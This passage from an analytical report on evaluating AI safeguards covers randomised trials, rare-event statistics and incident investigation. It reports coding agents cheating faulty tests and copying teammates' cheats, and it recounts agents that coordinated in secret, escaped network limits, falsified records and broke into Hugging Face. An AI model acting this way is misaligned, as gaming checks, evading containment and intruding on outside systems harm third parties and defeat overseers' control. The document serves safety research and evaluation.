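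Only 42.4% of contacts took part in the testing, so the ratio measures the effect of offering tests. Young and colleagues estimated a ratio of 0.86 for full participation, with a wider interval of 0.55 to 1.34. Infection levels were low to moderate during the trial, so it could not show how the two policies would compare in a severe wave. Ashcroft and colleagues note that daily testing was also an acceptable substitute in a second British trial, while one modelling study concluded that such policies could not contain outbreaks. Developers could copy this design to test whether a light identity check can replace a strict one, if they first state the largest rise in incidents they would accept.

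A trial can reveal little when the outcome is rare. *Covid-19 transmission in fitness centers in Norway* (Helsingen, Løberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in spring 2020 in which researchers gave 1,896 gym members in Oslo access to reopened gyms and kept 1,868 out. They had expected about 1% of each group to test positive after two weeks. Of the 3,016 people who returned a test, only one was infected. That person was in the group with access but had not visited the gym until the day of the test.

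The upper limit for the added risk was 0.156 percentage points, well below the 1 point that Helsingen and colleagues had chosen as acceptable. But only about 0.015% of Oslo's residents had tested positive in those two weeks, so the trial could not exclude an added risk ten times that rate. The gyms had reopened with distancing, extra cleaning and closed showers. The trial tested reopening together with all these precautions, so it could not show which of them mattered.

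### Experiments on AI agents

Researchers can run experiments on AI agents much faster than on villages. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Vaid preregistered them, fixing each design and analysis in advance. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. They had instructions to report faulty tests and not to get round them, so passing one counted as cheating.

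Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Among those who saw that an automated check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These two figures seem to come from live teams, in which agents were not randomly assigned to see a cheat. Some problems may make every agent more likely to cheat, so agents with a cheating teammate may have been more likely to cheat even without seeing the cheat.

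Planting the records removes this confounder. When Vaid did so with the same model, one accepted cheat raised the share from 44% to 96%. The randomised estimate is therefore 52 percentage points, which is still very large but well below the 90-point difference between 94% and 4%.

One of the experiments was factorial, varying both whether the record labelled the cheat as accepted and whether an honest agent warned the team. After a warning in the team chat, 82% of agents cheated if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, but only 20% if it had no label. In Vaid's other experiments, the rates without a warning were about 96% with the label and 64% without it. The warning thus reduced cheating by roughly 14 percentage points with the label and 44 without it, so testing it in only one of these settings would have given a badly wrong estimate for the other.

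Another experiment removed one feature of the record at a time. With the full record, 81 of 84 agents copied the cheat. Without the labels, 74 did, and without a sentence explaining that the system accepts work that passes the visible tests, 68 did. The two removals reduced the count by 7 and 13, or 20 in total. In a separate experiment where the record had neither feature, 54 of 84 agents cheated, 27 fewer than with the full record. The comparison is rough because it spans two experiments, but it illustrates how removing features one at a time understates their importance when each can partly substitute for the other.

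### Why whole groups must sometimes be randomised

The usual analysis of a randomised experiment assumes that one participant's treatment does not change another's outcome. Vaid's agents broke that assumption. He also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Part of that gap could be due to timing, since cheating became more common in later rounds, but the planted records show that agents do copy one another.

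After three rounds, 12% of agents cheated in networks where honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% in networks where the honest agents stayed silent. Suppose a developer had instead randomised individual agents within one network, giving half of them a safeguard that posts such warnings. Every agent could read the warnings, so cheating might fall from 30% to 15% in both halves. The experiment would then show no effect, even though the safeguard had halved cheating. Randomising whole networks avoids this error.

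Randomising whole groups reduces the effective sample size if agents in the same group tend to behave alike. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of agents per group and *ρ* is the correlation between two agents in the same group. The networks had 2,292 live agents, or 191 each. With a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 10.5, so they would provide about as much information as 218 independent agents. Vaid also compared networks in which an agent's neighbours were linked to one another, where cheating reached 26%, with networks whose links were random, where it reached 34%. He notes that the design had little power to detect such a difference.

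Human users also influence one another. For example, they share ways to evade a filter, and a teenager whose account is subject to an age check may borrow a friend's account.

### What developers can randomise

Developers could randomise many safeguards. The table lists possible designs.

| Measure | What to assign at random | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Accounts | One offender may hold accounts in both groups |
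| Warning to users | Accounts | Users may pass the warning on |
| Age check | Regions, or accounts if users seldom share them | Teenagers may use an adult's account |
| Monitor for teams of agents | Whole customer organisations | Fewer units, which differ greatly in size |
| Government audits | The order in which companies receive them | Very few frontier developers |

A developer that already runs a bundle may prefer a *remove-one* test, which switches off one safeguard for a random group and leaves the rest running. In the invented example, the test would show how many more incidents would occur without the filter alone or without the check alone, but not how many more would occur without both.

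A remove-one test of eight safeguards needs only nine groups, one with every safeguard on and eight with a different safeguard removed from each. But each estimate uses only two groups. If the groups are the same size and outcomes vary about equally in each, the test needs about 4.5 times as many sessions as a factorial experiment to estimate each effect as precisely. However, each safeguard is off in half of the sessions in a factorial experiment, compared with only a ninth in a remove-one test.

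Because a monitor also uncovers incidents, the developer must detect them in the same way in every group. The developer could run the monitor everywhere but let it intervene only in the treated group. Alternatively, reviewers who do not know which group each session belongs to could check a random sample from both groups, which would also avoid the problem with enrolment staff in Bangladesh.

If a developer wants every region to have the safeguards soon, it can randomise the order. In a *stepped-wedge* design, every group starts without the measure and receives it at a random time. To separate two measures, the developer must draw a separate order for each. One possible draw for four regions is:

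| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | Neither | Filter | Filter | Both | Both |
| Region B | Neither | Check | Both | Both | Both |
| Region C | Neither | Neither | Neither | Filter | Both |
| Region D | Neither | Neither | Check | Check | Both |

All four combinations are present in month 3, and every region has both measures by month 5. The analysis should compare regions within the same month because later months have more protected regions. If incidents were falling everywhere, a simple comparison of sessions with and without the filter would include that fall in the filter's estimated effect.

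Four regions are too few for strong conclusions. They can adopt each measure in only 24 different orders, so a test based on reshuffling the order cannot give a p-value below 1/24, or 0.042. Twenty regions would be much better. Effects that fade as attackers adapt also complicate the analysis, as they do in difference-in-differences studies.

Governments could use the same design for some duties. Hirt and colleagues note that Germany reportedly made €700 million available for mobile air filters, and suggest that a randomised roll-out could have tested the filters while distributing them. An AI regulator that cannot audit every company in its first year could choose the order of audits at random. This would work better for the many firms that use AI in hiring or lending than for the handful that build frontier models.

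### From the experiment to the world

Random assignment makes a comparison fair for the users, models and tasks in the experiment, but applying the result to other users, models or tasks requires further assumptions. Walport gives the same warning about medical trials, whose carefully selected participants may respond differently from the wider population.

Test prompts can introduce error if their mix of requests differs from that of real misuse. Suppose a filter blocks 98% of common dangerous requests and 58% of unusual ones. If common requests make up 80% of the test set, the filter blocks 90% of the test set overall. If they make up 20% of real misuse, it blocks 66% of real misuse. A developer can correct for this by weighting each type of request by its share of real misuse, but only for the types it knows about.

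Vaid's results varied greatly between tasks. In the networks without warnings, 30% of agents cheated on the first programming problem after three rounds. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Using only one of the two problems would have led to a very different conclusion about how readily cheating spreads.

The effects also varied between models, which developers replace within months. One accepted cheat raised cheating by 77 percentage points for gpt-4.1 and by 41 for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Even the ranking of developers may not last, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. An estimate of a safeguard's effect on one model is therefore a weak guide to its effect on the next. After each release, a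 developer could measure the effect again by keeping a small random group without the safeguard or by repeating a short remove-one test.

An experiment may also measure too narrow an outcome. Vaid tested an AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats. However, the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. A developer that measured only how many cheats the reviewer caught would have missed this later cheating.

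Offenders can also move from protected accounts to unprotected ones, which exaggerates a filter's effect, as switching between developers does. Once the filter covers every account, some offenders may turn to a competitor, which no experiment inside one company can measure. Researchers would need an outcome measured outside the company, such as the number of new deepfakes on public forums.

Small experiments can also exaggerate a filter's effect, because attackers have little reason to study a filter that affects 1% of accounts, but many will try to evade it when it affects everyone. Small experiments can understate the effect of a measure that works better when more people adopt it. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that near-universal mask use could have several times the effect they found with 42% of people wearing masks.

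### The ethics of withholding a safeguard

The main ethical objection is that the control group goes without a protection the developer believes works. Patients in a medical trial can consent to that risk, but a person who appears in a sexual deepfake may never have used the product and cannot consent to an experiment that leaves the filter off for someone else's account. The objection is especially strong if a monitor runs in the control group without blocking anything, because the developer could then detect a dangerous request and let it through.

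Companies already introduce many changes in stages, to catch faults before they reach everyone. If a safeguard will take five months to reach all regions anyway, randomising the order leaves the same number of regions unprotected each month as any other order would. It could still do more harm than starting with the regions at greatest risk. The developer can reduce this harm by protecting those regions first and randomising the order among the rest, but the estimate of the safeguard's effect will then apply only to the rest.

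Another reply is that untested safeguards carry risks too. A filter may refuse a legitimate medical question, and an identity check may exclude people without documents. *The Ethical Obligation for Research During Public Health Emergencies* argues that, in principle, measures such as masks and school closures should meet the same standards of evidence as drugs. This argument is persuasive when people really disagree about whether a measure does more good than harm. It cannot justify removing a safeguard that almost certainly prevents serious injury to measure its effect more precisely.

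Developers can often avoid leaving a group unprotected by comparing two versions of a safeguard, as the English schools did with isolation and daily testing. They can also decide in advance to stop the experiment if one group has clearly more incidents. Neither precaution is enough for safeguards against helping with biological weapons, where a single failure could kill many people. Developers should test those safeguards on simulated requests and keep them on for every real user.

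## Case investigations, near misses and rare events

Experiments and comparisons between places need enough events to compare, and the worst AI harms are too rare for that. Suppose a developer has 10 serious incidents in the year before it adds a safeguard and 5 in the year after, with equal usage, so the rate ratio is 0.5. If incidents occur independently, the standard error of its logarithm is √(1/10 + 1/5) = 0.55, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.46, so the safeguard may have done anything from preventing five-sixths of incidents to increasing them by nearly half.

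Even a record with no events puts an upper limit on how likely an event is. If each of *n* independent trials has probability *p* of an event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a thousand test runs without an escape are compatible with an escape rate of up to 0.3%. To show that a company's yearly risk of a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000, an analyst would need 3,000 company-years without one, which would take ten companies 300 years. The trials are also not independent, because a thousand runs of the same model share the same flaws.

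Estimating what one measure contributes takes far more data. As in the deepfake example, an analyst who wants an 80% chance of detecting that a measure halved the rate needs about 47 expected events from before the measure was adopted. For a catastrophe that happens once in 50 years, that would take about 2,350 years of records, and nobody would accept 47 catastrophes to get the estimate. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to use case comparisons, modelling and simulations as well as observed harms.

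### How an investigation finds a cause

Investigators of a single event try to determine whether it would have happened if something had been different. They reconstruct the sequence, establish which barriers failed and which one finally held, and work out what evidence each possible explanation would have left. Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerous instructions while a filter is running. If the filter misjudged the request, its log will contain the request with a low danger score. If the user went through another product that bypasses the filter, the log will not contain the request. Investigators can establish from this one case which of these happened, but not how many other requests the filter stopped.

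In a well-known example from nuclear power, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in September 1977, and cooling water escaped. Because of a misleading reading, the operators thought there was plenty of water and cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, running at only 9% power, suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that other operators could make the same mistake, but the company did not send its customers new instructions in time. In March 1979, the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, with the reactor near full power. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

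A count of accidents before March 1979 would have given little warning, but most of what went wrong in the later accident had already happened in the 1977 event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now searches reactor records for such *precursors*. For each event, it estimates the probability that the remaining barriers would also have failed, leading to core damage, and it counts the event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. The commission estimated the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

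Other high-risk industries also track near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for AI.

### The July 2026 break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows what an investigation of an AI incident can establish. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

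The agents used an internal service for installing software to leave one another messages, and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to test ideas for the others. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, so the failure to keep agents apart seems to have mattered a lot.

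| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Separation between agents | Agents began leaving messages in May. Repairs wiped their message board on 6 July, and they built another within days |
| Limits on internet access | Agents got round them in May and again, through a different flaw, in July |
| Alerts to staff | An alert on 27 June led responders to the evaluation, but they advised that it need not stop |
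| Monitoring of agents' written reasoning | Not running on these evaluations |
| Safety instructions and automatic review used in products | Not running on these evaluations |
| Hugging Face's own defences | Agents broke through on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July |

In early July, OpenAI blocked the routes it had identified, but the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again within days. Closing individual flaws was therefore not enough while the agents kept looking for new ones.

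The agents' motive for attacking Hugging Face was less obvious. In July, OpenAI said that its model had looked for secret information with which to cheat the evaluation, which suggests that the agents wanted the answers. But they had worked out how to generate the correct answers days before the attack, within hours of setting up their main message board. They may have attacked because, according to their written reasoning, they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way.

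Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents' behaviour supports this conclusion, which matters because an agent's written reasoning may not reveal its real motive. OpenAI's scorer did not actually make this check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver, though it also reports the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. The motive affects which remedy to choose, because hiding the answers better would probably have done little to stop agents that already had them.

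Impossible tasks seem to have contributed too. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This does not prove that frustration with a task made agents cheat, because agents may also spend longer on tasks they cannot solve, which gives them more time to find the board.

The end of the attack has more than one possible cause. By early on 12 July, activity had already fallen sharply and many agents had stopped, including the 11 that an AI classifier had identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended those runs, but they do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, which can have stopped only the remaining activity.

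### Testing safeguards that were not running

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether the missing safeguards would have helped. Its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The agents' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. According to OpenAI's technical report, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it checked.

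These results make it plausible that the safeguards would have prevented the break-in, but they probably overstate how reliable the safeguards are. OpenAI ran the tests itself, called some of them preliminary, and had used its findings about the incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the alert of 27 June did not lead anyone to stop the evaluation.

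Nor can anyone add the safeguards' effects together, since the monitoring and the product instructions might each have prevented the break-in alone.

Wijk and colleagues could not check OpenAI's tests. Their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, and they had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not rerun the evaluation with one safeguard added. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. These AI analysts made mistakes and sometimes described malicious acts too charitably. About 7% of the records also contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified, apparently as small trials.

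To test whether their records were complete, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had records from the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the message board. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers state that, apart from the removals they marked, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. The evidence is therefore strong for the sequence of events and fairly strong for the motive. The evidence for what each safeguard would have done comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

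### Why later calm would not identify the measure that worked

OpenAI and governments took many steps in the following months.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 July | OpenAI | Disabled the evaluation, cut network access, and stopped training and using the main model involved |
| 2 August | European Commission | Gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models, as long planned |
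| August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| August | OpenAI | Announced stronger isolation, wider monitoring of agents' reasoning, and a rule that staff should pause a run if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes |
| August onwards | OpenAI | Expanded training that teaches agents to stop at impossible tasks and distrust unauthorised instructions |
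| October | US government | Told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and published voluntary practices for responding to them |

If similar break-ins would otherwise occur once a year on average, there is a 61% chance of seeing none in the six months after these measures, even if none of the measures works. The pause also reduced the number of runs in which anything could go wrong, just as Cruise had no collisions while its cars were parked.

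OpenAI had reasons to act besides the break-in. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that the company had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability it classes as critical. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). The safeguards thus arrived together with a more capable model, which would confound any comparison of incidents before and after August.

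Records from the months without break-ins could help show which measure prevented them. If the stronger isolation is responsible, the logs should contain failed attempts to reach the internet. If the new training is responsible, each run should contain fewer such attempts. If the monitoring is responsible, the logs should show that staff stopped runs after alerts. To use this evidence, OpenAI would have to count attempts the same way before and after August, using old records for the earlier count.

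### Expert judgement about why a risk is low

Experts sometimes attribute safety to particular causes when no catastrophe has happened. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The report made separate claims about what the models could do covertly, how likely they were to be misaligned, and whether safeguards would limit the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

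That distinction matters for the next model. In the invented figures below, a catastrophe requires a model that can cause one, is misaligned, and gets past the safeguards. Each probability applies only if the conditions to its left hold.

| Main reason for the low risk | Capable | Misaligned | Gets past safeguards | Risk now | Risk if "capable" rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | 1% | 50% | 20% | 0.1% | 5% |
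| Good alignment | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.25% |

Both rows are equally consistent with a period without a catastrophe, but as models improve, the risk grows 50-fold in the first row and only 2.5-fold in the second.

Researchers can test capability fairly directly, for example by asking a model to complete a harmful task without a monitor noticing. If it fails repeatedly despite help and encouragement, it probably lacks the ability, unless it is failing on purpose. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment, because a model may recognise a test and behave better. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, and adds that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. To credit the safeguards, researchers would need evidence that the safeguards stop a capable model that is really trying to get past them.

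It was therefore reasonable to give most of the credit to limited capability, but the reviewers were only modestly confident. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Outsiders have even less evidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have overestimated the safeguards even if they reasoned correctly. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

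Anthropic removed much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR was able to disclose which conclusions depended on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

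### Near misses as a substitute for disasters

Near misses are far more common than catastrophes, so a measure's effect on them is easier to estimate. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved at the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones.

A count of near misses is useful only if a measure that reduces near misses also reduces serious harm. Suppose agents escape their test environments 200 times a year. Of these escapes, 190 each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to serious harm, and the other 10 each have a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of serious harms is 190/10,000 + 10/100 = 0.119 a year.

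| Measure | Escapes per year | Fall in escapes | Expected serious harms | Fall in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | | 0.119 | |
| Prevents 150 of the minor escapes | 50 | 75% | 0.104 | 13% |
| Prevents 8 of the dangerous escapes | 192 | 4% | 0.039 | 67% |

A developer that counted every escape equally would choose the wrong measure. Weighting each escape by its danger, as nuclear regulators do with accident precursors, solves this if the probabilities are roughly right. Nuclear engineers can base their probabilities on decades of data on how often valves and pumps fail. AI developers have nothing comparable, so their weights would rest mostly on expert judgement. They should therefore publish how the ranking of measures changes under different weights.

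Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain why better data may not appear on their own. Insurers have sold cover against cyberattacks for years, yet their claims records often do not show which safeguards were in place during an attack, partly because the lawyers who oversee investigations sometimes do not want this recorded.

A measure can also reduce the near misses that a developer sees without making its agents safer. If a developer trains agents to avoid behavior that its monitor flags, the agents may learn to misbehave in ways that the monitor misses. Alerts would then become less frequent while the danger stayed the same or grew. Checking a random sample of runs by another method would help reveal this.

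### The case against learning from single cases

One criticism of case investigations is that knowing the outcome makes earlier decisions look worse than they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Almost anyone who knew what would happen in July would have stopped the evaluation after the alert of 27 June. But judging whether the responders were careless requires knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

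Investigators also mainly see cases in which barriers failed. Suppose an isolation system stops 9,990 of 10,000 attempts to reach the internet. Someone who examines only the 10 escapes will find that it failed every time, and may recommend replacing the developer's best safeguard. The METR investigation has a related limit because its records came almost entirely from agents that had used the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the records could not show what kept the others away from the board.

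These are good reasons not to estimate a safeguard's average effect from a single incident, but much weaker reasons to ignore such incidents, because an investigation can reveal mechanisms that a count leaves out. A database might record the break-in as one entry, without showing that the agents already had the answers, that they pooled their discoveries, or that they found new routes after OpenAI closed the old ones. Each of these facts bears on which measures could work, and one well-documented case is enough to establish them.

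AI developers can also reduce the problem of seeing only failures by keeping records of uneventful runs. Investigators could apply the same method to a random sample of those runs and see how often each barrier stopped something. Sidhu and colleagues describe the records this would require, including agents' actions, changes to their tasks and permissions, and staff decisions about safeguards and alerts.

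Investigators can sometimes rerun an AI incident, unlike a plane crash. After the break-in, OpenAI encrypted the main model and barred its researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution, but it also prevented outside investigators from repeating the evaluation. A regulator could require developers to preserve such a model so that investigators can run it many times in a sealed environment, adding one safeguard at a time, and measure how often each safeguard stops the same behaviour.
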